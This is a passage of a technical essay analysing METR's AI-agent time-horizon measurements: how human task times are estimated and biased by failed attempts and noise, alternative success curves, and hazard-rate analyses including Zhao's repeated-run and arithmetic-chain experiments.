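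With the exponential utility, an average deadline of one hour, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate requires 666 runs with a limit of 60 × ln 20 minutes, or about three hours. The runs take at most 2,000 hours in total, even if the mean completion time is infinite. The limit has to be longer if the user values late answers more. For example, if the utility halves with every doubling of time after the first hour, the limit has to be 20 hours and the total can reach 13,300 hours.

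The guarantee covers the worst case, and many runs would end well before the cap. But it assumes each run is an independent draw from the problems the user cares about. Running 20 tasks 33 times each gives almost the same number of runs but much less information about how the agent would do on other tasks.

### Agents that return wrong answers

The assumption that every answer is correct does not hold for AI agents. A score based only on when runs end would count the two wrong answers in the ten-run example as quick successes. At a minimum, the score must account for both the time and the correctness of each answer.

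In an appendix, Graham and colleagues extend their theory to answers of varying quality, so that utility depends on quality as well as time. They assume that the user always has a fallback of known quality, such as a program's default settings, and never has to accept anything worse. This assumption holds for a delivery route, whose length the user can check before sending out the drivers, but not for a wrong answer that looks right. A faulty repair that reaches customers can be worse than no repair, so its utility should be lower than that of a run that never finishes. The theory has no such values because its utilities don't go below zero.

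Harmful answers also conflict with eagerness. A wrong answer does no harm if it arrives after the deadline, because nobody uses it, so it is better for harmful answers to arrive later. To apply the theory to agents, a user would have to estimate how often wrong answers get past the available checks, how much damage those answers do and what the checks cost.

The damage from wrong answers can outweigh the cost of running time. Suppose each correct answer in the ten-run example is worth $20 and running time costs 10 cents a minute. If wrong answers do no harm, the five correct answers bring in $100 and the 295 minutes cost $29.50, which leaves $7.05 per run. If finding and undoing each of the two wrong answers costs $30, only $1.05 per run remains. If each one costs more than $35.25, the user would do better not to run the agent.

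## How long tasks take people, and what failed attempts do to the estimate

METR measures time horizons in human time, so it has to time people doing the tasks, and they often fail. Kwa and colleagues took all but their shortest tasks from two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and only 286 of the 558 human attempts at those tasks succeeded. METR calculates human times from the successful attempts alone, which tends to make tasks look shorter than they are and the agents that solve them look less capable than they are.

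### From timed attempts to one number

METR hires skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. An automatic scorer checks whether they succeeded.

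METR's contractors have never seen the task before. An employee who already knew the code would probably finish sooner, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. The best engineers would also be faster than the contractors.

A task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the 2026 version of the suite, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead, sometimes because nobody attempted the task and sometimes because everyone who did failed. The suite includes 66 very short tasks that METR timed separately. If all 66 have measured times, about 40% of the remaining tasks rely on an expert's estimate. In January, METR acknowledged that most of its longer tasks had no timings.

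People worked on each of the five RE-Bench tasks for a set eight hours, so there are no finishing times to measure, and the human time for each task is the eight hours allowed.

### Three averages of the same times

Suppose five people complete a task in 1, 2, 2, 4 and 16 hours. The product of these times is 256, and the geometric mean is its fifth root, about 3.03 hours. The second column shows the results if the slowest person takes 32 hours instead.

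| Average | Slowest takes 16 hours | Slowest takes 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.0 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Geometric mean | 3.0 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.0 hours | 8.2 hours |

One slow person can dominate the arithmetic mean but has much less effect on the geometric mean. The geometric mean also suits the time-horizon formula, which uses the logarithm of human time. If times are log-normal and only three or four are available, the geometric mean estimates the population median more precisely than the sample median does.

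An employer who wants to know the wage bill needs the arithmetic mean. The five people worked 25 hours in total, but five times the geometric mean is only 15 hours.

### What dropping a failed attempt does

Now suppose that everyone has to stop after eight hours. The person who needed 16 hours fails, and the evaluator knows only that this person would have taken more than eight. These are the possible estimates of the task's human time:

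| Treatment of the fifth attempt | Human time |
|---|---|
| Drop it | 2.0 hours |
| Count it as a success at 8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Count it as longer than 8 hours and fit a log-normal | 2.9 hours |
| Let the person finish | 3.0 hours |

The third method is the maximum-likelihood approach used for unfinished agent runs. Its estimate is so close to 3.0 partly by luck, because five attempts are too few to determine a distribution precisely.

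The error grows with task length. The next table assumes that human times are log-normal with a σ of 0.78, METR's estimate for repeated attempts at the same task, and that everyone stops after eight hours.

| True median | Share who succeed | Geometric mean of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

A 16-hour task and an 8-hour task appear to take people almost the same time, because only unusually fast people finish either within the time limit. An agent that could do half of all 8-hour tasks would have a measured horizon of about four hours.

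### METR's reason for leaving failures out

In its January note, METR says it left out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. It adds that treating a failure after X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours would increase the measured task lengths. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* says METR is reluctant to use its data on how reliably people succeed because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

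Whether METR can safely drop a failed attempt depends on when the person stopped and why.

| What happened | What it reveals about the task's length | Effect of dropping the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The computer failed in the first minute | Nothing | None |
| Another job called the person away after five hours | This person needed more than five hours | Estimate too short |
| The person got stuck and gave up after five hours | This person probably needed much more than five hours | Estimate too short, by more |
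| The person lacked a skill that the task requires | Little about people who have the skill | None, if human time means the time of people who have the skill |

The second row is a problem for METR's argument, because dropping these attempts biases the estimate even though people stopped for a reason unrelated to the task. Being called away to other work, like a random server crash, stops more long attempts than short ones. If half of the people need two hours, the other half need eight, and they are called away once every ten hours on average, the geometric mean of the successes is 3.3 hours instead of four. Poor incentives would have a similar effect, since people have more time to lose interest in a long task. The effect would be larger if people who are stuck lose interest first.

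METR's argument works better for people who failed because they lacked a necessary skill. Survival analysis would treat them as if they would eventually have succeeded, which would make the task look too long. If only some of the failures were of this kind, dropping them all makes the estimate too short, and censoring them all could make it too long. METR could narrow the range by publishing when and why each person stopped.

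*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that even imperfect data on human failures are worth using. It compares an agent's success rate with people's on tasks of the same length, rather than finding the length at which the agent's success rate falls to a fixed 50%. On tasks that only half of METR's contractors completed, an agent with a 50% success rate does as well as they did. But if the contractors would have succeeded more often with better incentives, this comparison overstates the agent's ability relative to people's.

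### The reanalysis of November 2026

METR's calculation treats each human completion time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 29, 2026) is a reanalysis that accounts for failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and METR's rough estimates for tasks where nobody succeeded.

| Change to the analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Take failed human attempts into account | Time horizons rise by 28% to 47% |
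| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
| Shift human times by the typical spread between people | Time horizons move by a factor of 2.3, up or down |
| Any variation tested | Doubling time moves by less than 10% |

The rise of 28% to 47% is plausible, but the most extreme case would be much larger. If half of all attempts failed, and everyone who failed would have been slower than everyone who succeeded, then with a σ of 0.78 true human times would be 86% longer than the geometric mean of the successes. The difference would be even larger if the slowest attempts are missing from the data used to estimate METR's σ, because that σ would then be too low.

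Random errors in human times add little to the confidence intervals because they partly cancel across more than 200 tasks. Accounting for them would widen an interval that extends by a factor of 2 in each direction to a factor of roughly 2.2. Systematic errors don't cancel, so if METR's contractors were all unusually fast, or all unusually slow, every human time and every horizon would be off in the same direction.

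The doubling time is more robust, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that the true human time t′ is related to METR's figure t by

t′ = c × t^γ

Substituting this into the time-horizon formula changes a horizon of h to c × h^γ. The constant c multiplies every horizon equally, so it doesn't affect how fast horizons grow. The new doubling time is the old one divided by γ. For example, if the correction for failed attempts is 28% for a weak agent and 47% for an agent with a horizon 100 times as long, then γ is 1.03 and the doubling time falls by only 3%.

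ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have timed stronger people on harder tasks, a possible bias that can't be checked with the available data. Suppose the people who did the 8-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the 5-minute tasks. The second group would then have needed 16 hours for the long tasks. Growth from 5 minutes to 16 hours is 7.6 doublings, compared with 6.6 for growth from 5 minutes to 8 hours. With one more doubling over the same period, the doubling time would be 13% shorter. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this. METR does say that its contractors on software tasks had more experience than those on machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, so skill did vary across the suite.

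METR makes a similar point about the trend in its January note. Its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings, so a twofold error at one end hardly changes the long-run doubling time. But Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, pointed out that if METR systematically misjudged the length of the longest tasks, it could also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. For example, growth from 2 hours to 16 is only three doublings, and a twofold error in the longest tasks would add or remove one.

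### Noise in the human times

METR's March note measures how far single timings stray from a task's true length, using tasks that several people completed. About 80% of attempts fall within a factor of 3 of that length. To measure the error in expert estimates, METR used tasks that were estimated first and successfully timed later, and found 80% of the estimates within a factor of 4. Averaging two successful attempts reduces the error in timings, and with a σ of 0.78, 80% of the geometric means fall within a factor of 2.

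Even random errors in recorded task times can bias the measured horizon of the most capable agents. With METR's figure for the error in expert estimates, about one in ten tasks that take 5 hours would be recorded as taking over 20. An agent that can do 5-hour tasks may solve one of these and get credit for a 20-hour task. Other tasks are underestimated, but the suite has few very long tasks to which this could happen, so the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates.

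METR tried two corrections. The first was to cap every task at eight hours, which reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. The second, called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds more noise on purpose and observes the effect:

1. Add random errors to the human times, with λ times the variance of the errors already there. Do this 200 times for each value of λ, and calculate the horizon each time.
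2. Fit the curve exp(bλ) to the ratio between the new horizon and the original one.
3. Extend the curve back to λ = −1, which represents data with no errors, and multiply the original horizon by exp(−b).

For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowers the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes. The result is very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the horizon rose by between 0% and 150%. Overall, METR judges that noise may inflate the horizons of leading models enough to require a 30% reduction, but it can't rule out anything between 0% and 60%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, noise made little difference to 50% horizons. Noise lowers 80% horizons, and METR's rough correction raises them by about 20%.

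Noise and failed attempts therefore bias the leading models' horizons in opposite directions. If both corrections apply to Opus 4.6 and can be multiplied, its 12-hour horizon becomes 11 hours (12 × 1.28 × 0.7) at the low end of the correction for failures and 12 hours at the high end. The two errors would nearly cancel, but only by coincidence. With METR's full range for noise, the corrected horizon could be anywhere from 6 to 18 hours.

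### The curve and the choice of tasks

METR also found an error in its fitting procedure, which it corrected on March 3, 2026. The procedure penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Several other curves would have been reasonable. METR tried some that never predict success with certainty on easy tasks, some with thicker tails, some that give every model the same slope, and some that assume no particular formula. These alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the curves, METR left out one family of related tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest. The logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted best. For Opus 4.6, it implies a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours, compared with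 12 hours under the standard method. After the SIMEX correction, the two estimates nearly match, at 7 hours 51 minutes and 7 hours 38 minutes.

METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling choices, and its confidence intervals include this uncertainty. The intervals have usually extended by a factor of about 2 in each direction, but they are wider for recent models, which solve most of the suite. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates these intervals by resampling its own tasks, so they don't cover other kinds of work. In its January note, METR reports that horizons for using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research. It also says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse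 tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, because no agent could reach 99% at any length if 2% of the tasks were broken.

### The thin top of the range

The first version of the suite had 170 tasks, 14 of which took people eight hours or more. In January, METR (2026) raised these numbers to 228 and 31 in Time Horizon 1.1, but no task took more than 30 hours. METR concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* that it had to build much longer tasks.

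Opus 4.6 came out that month and nearly exhausted the suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the lengths of long tasks are more likely to be guesses.

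To calculate the interval, METR randomly resamples the task families, tasks and runs and fits a curve to each sample. The interval extends much further up than down because some samples leave out most of the tasks that Opus 4.6 failed. In those samples, the fitted curve is still above 50% at the longest task and falls to 50% only at a length for which there are no data. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice as long as any task in the suite.

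Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of results can change the horizon a lot. *How to game the METR plot* made this argument about the relevant range of task lengths, which then contained only 14 tasks. It pointed out that many were cybersecurity and machine-learning problems, which AI companies were training their models to solve anyway. In March, METR recalculated the horizons without the 34 publicly available tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

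Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of runs, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised solutions, and Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR suspects the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

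On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. One can treat such a measurement as censored, like a run that reached its time limit. The agent's horizon is probably long, but we can't tell from the measurement whether it is 20 hours or 60. Fitting a trend line to the exact figure leaves out this uncertainty.

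### Longer tasks in the November update

The update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November extended this range with much longer tasks and added more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. Faisal cites a horizon of about a work week for recent models, which is well above the 16-hour limit. If a work week is 40 hours, that horizon is also longer than any task in the previous suite.

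The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is close to the pace of 2025. METR's January note says horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, which works out to one doubling every 3.5 months. The same note puts the long-run doubling time at six to seven months, so 3.6 months is an acceleration relative to the long-run trend but not to 2025.

Some of the new tasks require judgement, and the models did worse on them. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. So a time horizon of a work week on software tasks with a clear test of success doesn't mean a model can do a week's worth of other research work. Human times are also harder to define for open-ended tasks, because no automatic scorer can determine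 whether a person has finished.

Timing people on week-long tasks is expensive. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of professional work, and if half fail, only two provide a completion time. An expert's estimate costs far less. But if the error METR found on its earlier tasks also applies to these, a fifth of tasks estimated at 40 hours would really take less than 10 hours or more than 160. The estimates could also all be too high or all be too low, and adding more tasks wouldn't correct that.

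For even longer work, the time one person needs may no longer be a good measure of difficulty. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people, whereas a month-long software project is fairly easy to divide. A project that takes one person a month may therefore consist mostly of shorter tasks. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed instead using the calendar time a large team would need. A year of work that a team could finish in two weeks would then count as a two-week task.

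## What falling success on longer tasks shows about how agents fail

An agent with a 50% time horizon of 8 hours fails most 16-hour tasks, even though a 16-hour task might seem to be just two 8-hour tasks in a row. To explain this, several researchers have treated the success curve as a survival curve S(t), where t is the time a human would need and the event is failure. The hazard is then the agent's rate of failure per minute of human time. If the hazard falls during a task, an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second, and if it rises, the agent is more likely to fail later, perhaps because mistakes accumulate. METR's data don't show directly whether the hazard rises or falls, because they record only whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong.

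### A constant risk per human minute

Ord proposed the simplest explanation in 2025, a constant hazard. Suppose a task consists of N equal parts, the agent has to get every part right, and the parts are independent. If it gets each part right with probability q, it completes the task with probability q^N. In terms of human time and the 50% horizon h, this is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An hour of work carries the same risk of failure however it is divided, whether it is one 60-minute task, six 10-minute parts, or a 20-minute part and forty 1-minute parts. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

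If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon at success rate p is h × log p / log 0.5. The 80% horizon is therefore about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7 and the 99% horizon about 1/70. At high success rates, each tenfold reduction in the failure rate divides the horizon by about ten.

Kwa and colleagues had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model. The ratio is 1/4 rather than the 1/3 that a constant hazard predicts, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. A constant hazard also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons had almost the same doubling time, 212 and 213 days. But any curve that keeps its shape while its scale grows would produce matching doubling times, so the match is no evidence for a constant hazard in particular.

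Ord argued that if the hazard is constant, agents probably fail long tasks because these contain more subtasks, any of which can cause the whole task to fail, and because agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rate seemed to fall more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes. Ord also noted that the curve combines people of different ability, which would slow its fall even if each person had a constant hazard.

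### Weibull fits and a change of mind

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter, κ, was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. A κ below 1 means that the hazard falls as the task goes on. In early February, Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The Weibull curve's better fit was weak evidence on its own, because it has one more parameter than the constant-hazard curve and so always fits at least as well, but κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

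The shape parameter had hardly changed as models improved. Progress came from changes in the other parameter, which lowered the hazard at all times. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5's shape parameter to be closer to that of humans, because its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon only average, and he was puzzled when it wasn't.

With a Weibull curve, the horizon at success rate p is

h × (log p / log 0.5)^(1/κ)

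A smaller κ gives shorter horizons at high success rates. The table shows this for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, and includes METR's log-logistic curve with β = 1.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 91 minutes | 8.7 minutes | 6% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 2.5 hours | 67 minutes | 6.1 minutes | 20% |
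| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 2.8 hours | 74 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 9% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 31 seconds | 20% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.37 (people) | 28 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 0.4 seconds | 31% |

The log-logistic curve and the Weibull with κ = 0.6 agree on 40-hour tasks, but the task lengths they give for 99% success differ 12-fold. Ord reports a 20-fold difference between the curves fitted to METR's data. The 0.4 seconds in the last row also shows that such an extrapolation is of little use, since no task takes a person so little time.

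The quality of the fit doesn't determine which curve to use. The log-logistic fit slightly better in Hamilton's analysis, while Ord slightly favoured the Weibull because it seemed more plausible before considering the fit, and called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested both curves on task families left out of the fit and found that they predicted about equally well.

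A κ below 1 could also come from failures unrelated to task length. METR found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. If 2% of runs fail at any length, for example because of a faulty scorer, and the hazard is otherwise constant, the success curve drops two points at the very start and then declines steadily. A Weibull curve can reproduce that early drop only with a κ below 1, which would make the hazard appear to keep falling.

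### Different tasks on one curve

The hazard may fall across a set of tasks even if it is constant within each one. This would happen if half the tasks of every length were hard for the agent, with a half-life of one human hour, and the other half were easy, with a half-life of 16 hours.

| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% |
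| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |
| 16 hours | almost none | 50% | 25% |

The overall hazard falls from 0.37 per hour at the start to 0.04 at 16 hours, because nearly all the long tasks that the agent still solves are easy. Ord raised this possible explanation in a footnote to the 2025 paper. A Weibull curve through the 1-hour and 16-hour results has a κ of 0.53, slightly below the range that Hamilton found for leading models.

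METR's curve can also arise this way. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less is an average of constant-hazard curves. At β = 1, the average is the gamma mixture used earlier for running times, with a = 1. β is 1 or less when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues generally found that it was, so most of their curves are consistent with a constant hazard within each task.

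### Evidence of hidden difficulty

Repeated runs show that tasks of equal human time do differ in this way. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. All runs of a task by the same system agreed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if success depended only on the system and the task's human time.

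Runs of a task could also agree because they share a server fault or start under the same conditions. Zhao tested this by comparing runs of the same task launched together with runs launched at different times. On average, runs launched together agreed no more often. But the test would usually miss a modest correlation, so shared conditions may explain some of the agreement.

Nguyen and Fithian found that success rates are nearly flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, which is also hard to explain without hidden difficulty. If the curve reflected the hazard rate during a run, agents would have to almost stop making mistakes after the second minute and start again after the thirtieth. It is far more likely that METR's 30-minute tasks happen to be hardly more difficult for AI systems than its 2-minute ones. At least in this range, the success curve reflects the difficulty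 of the tasks rather than how the risk of failure changes during a run.

Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted held-out results better than METR's formula with a common slope on all twelve of their measures. The improvement came mostly from older systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the most capable systems, their curves nearly match METR's, so the flat stretch has little effect on the horizons of current models. They warn that the relation could become flat or steep again for tasks longer than METR's 30-hour maximum.

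Hidden difficulty also affects what an 80% horizon means. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, separates two definitions. The typical 80% horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal 80% horizon is the length at which it solves 80% of randomly chosen tasks. The marginal horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the average more than easy tasks can raise it. If easy, average and hard tasks are equally common, and an agent solves 99%, 80% and 20% of them respectively, it solves 66% overall. At 50% the two definitions agree, because easy tasks raise the average as much as hard tasks lower it.

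For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal 80% horizon of 48 seconds. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR had overstated 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. In the comments, Thomas Kwa and Alex Barry, who work with METR, replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition because it fits the curve to all tasks of a given length, both easy and hard. Moss accepted that METR's figure wasn't the typical horizon but doubted that it was the marginal horizon.

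Barry's Bayesian model also used the marginal definition, and its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as high as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's estimate was low because it counted errors in the estimated human times as hidden difficulty. If a task recorded at one hour really takes four, agents will fail it more often than a typical one-hour task. Agents' results therefore show that hidden difficulty exists, but not how much would remain if the human times were exact.

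### What one success curve can show

Zhao works out what these data can reveal about the hazard inside a task. In Zhao's model, task i has a hidden difficulty Zᵢ, which multiplies its hazard throughout. An agent completes it with probability

pᵢ = exp(−Zᵢ × (t/s)^k)

Here k is the shape within a single task, while κ described the curve for all tasks together. Z can have any distribution, as long as it is the same at every human time.

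Averaging over tasks of different difficulty can flatten a success curve but never steepen it. If a Weibull success curve has shape κ, the shape within a task, k, can therefore be any value from κ up. The same holds for METR's log-logistic curve, with β in place of κ. So Hamilton's κ of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6. The hazard within a task could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2), and the curve alone could not rule out the last two, however many tasks METR added.

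### What repeated runs add

A second run of the same task supplies the missing information, because both runs share the task's hidden difficulty. If the runs are otherwise independent, both succeed with probability

pᵢ² = exp(−2Zᵢ × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Zᵢ × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance that a single run completes a task of the same hidden difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over all tasks gives

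P(two runs both succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

The left side is pass^2 at length t. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, because the agent faces two hours of the same risk either way. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so succeeding twice at a one-hour task is more likely than succeeding once at a two-hour task. It is then as likely as succeeding once at a task shorter than two hours.

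The next table gives three shapes that produce exactly the same success curve for single runs, a log-logistic with β = 0.8.

| Shape k within a task | Hazard during a task | Two successes at 1 hour are as likely as one at | Both runs succeed at the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls | 2.4 hours | 33% |
| 1 | Constant | 2 hours | 36% |
| 2 | Rises | 1.4 hours | 43% |

GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks, which contributes 33 percentage points to its overall rate of succeeding twice in a row. Another third had mixed results. If its success rate on those averages 50%, it would succeed twice in a row between a quarter and a third of the time. That makes the overall rate 42% to 44%, or slightly less after correcting for the small number of runs per task. These rough figures suggest a rising hazard, but the constant and rising cases differ by only seven points, so measuring k with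 any precision takes many tasks.

Zhao also derives a value of k from a finding by Merlet Echavarría, who used METR's data to estimate the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing in all four of four attempts. This length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter, and the measured ratio corresponds to a k of about 1.6.

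### METR's runs reanalysed

Zhao applied the two-run method to METR's public data from both versions of its task suite. Zhao counts a model as frontier if its 50% horizon is at least 100 minutes. The table gives the number of frontier models whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely in the range that indicates a rising hazard.

| Data used | Original suite | 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
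| Only pairs launched at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks timed on people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | not possible | 0 of 6 |

In more than 600 combinations of model and method, no interval lay entirely within the range for a falling hazard. Zhao does not treat this as proof that there is no falling hazard. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate of k is 1.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.4.

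The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker. In the 2026 suite, it disappears when Zhao uses only the tasks that METR timed people on. Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the estimates also changed. A 1/k of 1 means a constant hazard, and the median across all models, not just the frontier ones, was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with only the timed tasks and 0.98 with only the tasks whose times were estimated.

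The median was lower for the full set than for either part, which suggests that mixing the two kinds of task contributes to the result, although the last median covers fewer models. METR timed humans on most of its short tasks but estimated the human times for most of its long ones, so the mix changes with length. If estimated tasks have a different success curve, this change can look like a change in the hazard. Random errors in human times would usually raise 1/k, so they are unlikely to have caused an apparent rise in the hazard. Zhao considers both explanations possible but has established neither.

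Another risk is that runs launched together may succeed or fail together more often than independent runs would, which would look like a rising hazard under this method. Using only runs launched at different times avoids most of the problem, but just five frontier models in the 2026 suite have enough such runs. The original suite gives the strongest result, since the estimates for all five of its frontier models still indicate a rising hazard when only these runs are used. For two of them, o3 and GPT-5, β is slightly above 1, so the single-run curve also suggests a rising hazard.

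### The prefix assumption

Even a precise estimate of k describes what happens during a run only if the prefix assumption holds. METR runs each task at one length, so the data doesn't include the first hour of a two-hour task as a separate task.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of two-hour tasks. If the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task, 90% of runs survive it and two thirds of those survive the second hour, so the hazard nearly quadruples. But longer tasks may also have bigger codebases and longer instructions, which make them harder from the first minute. The agent might then have a 77% chance of getting through each hour of a two-hour task, which also gives about 60% overall, but with a constant hazard.

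Zhao proves that no analysis of final outcomes can separate these cases, however many runs there are. As long as success falls with length, a single survival curve will fit the results, as if every short task were the beginning of a longer one. Final outcomes can refute that assumption only in special cases, such as when an agent does better on the longer tasks.

In a simple version of the model, the hazard within a run has shape k, and the risk at every point of a task also grows as the task's length to the power η. The shape measured from final outcomes is then k + η. Opus 4.6's measured shape of 1.9 could mean that the hazard rises steeply during a run, or that it is constant during a run (k = 1) but higher on longer tasks, growing almost in proportion to their length (η = 0.9).

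### A controlled test

To test the prefix assumption, Zhao needed long tasks that begin with the same steps as short ones. The tasks are chains of simple arithmetic. The model receives a starting number and two lists, multiplies the number by the first entry of one list, adds the first entry of the other, and repeats this on the result with the next entries. A chain of 24 steps is the first half of a chain of 48, and a program can check every step.

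In the pilot, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that reasons before it answers, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48. Being part of a longer task made the same steps harder. The model got them right less often in the longer version for 65 of the chains, more often for 17 and equally often for 18.

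Further tests on new chains gave gaps of 14.0, 12.8 and 9.5 percentage points, compared with 15.5 in the pilot. The gap was 31.5 points between 48 and 96 steps for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which needed longer chains before it made enough mistakes. Zhao's program couldn't read an answer in 69 of that model's 800 long runs and counted them as failures. Counting all 69 as correct would still leave a gap of at least 22.8 points.

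Most of Qwen3-8B's extra failures in long chains came late in the steps that long and short chains share. With the settings its developers recommend, the model was about as reliable on the first six steps of long chains as on those of short ones. On steps 19 to 24, its failure rate was 1.8% when the chain ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued.

Zhao then separately varied the length of the lists and the number of steps requested. For Qwen3-8B, longer lists accounted for 11.5 points, more than the 9.5-point gap in that experiment. Requesting more steps added 1.3 points, which could be chance, and an extra instruction used in the comparison reduced the gap by 3.3 points. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt, which is tiny by the standards of research on long inputs. They also made the model write about 40% more, so the cause could be either looking up entries in a longer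 list or reasoning for longer. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists explained about half of the gap and requesting more steps about a third.

The hazard also rose within the long runs. With a constant hazard, completing 48 steps would be as likely as getting through the first 24 steps in both of two separate runs, but in the pilot it was 49.5 percentage points less likely. This comparison doesn't need the prefix assumption because it uses only runs of the same length. Both effects were therefore present, and the method based on final outcomes combined them. That method estimated a k of about 7.4 in the pilot, but only 3.8 when applied to checkpoints within the long runs.

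When Zhao gave the model the correct value after step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its failure rate fell to that of a short chain. This is consistent with the effect of shorter lists, but starting a new task also removed the model's earlier reasoning.

These experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail, but they don't show that it fails in METR's tasks. They used two small models and one kind of arithmetic, without tools or an environment that reports errors. A software agent can run tests and repair its work, and a task estimated to take a person two hours isn't necessarily a one-hour task with twice as many steps. Nobody has yet checked whether METR's longer tasks are harder at the start.

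### Mistakes inside a run

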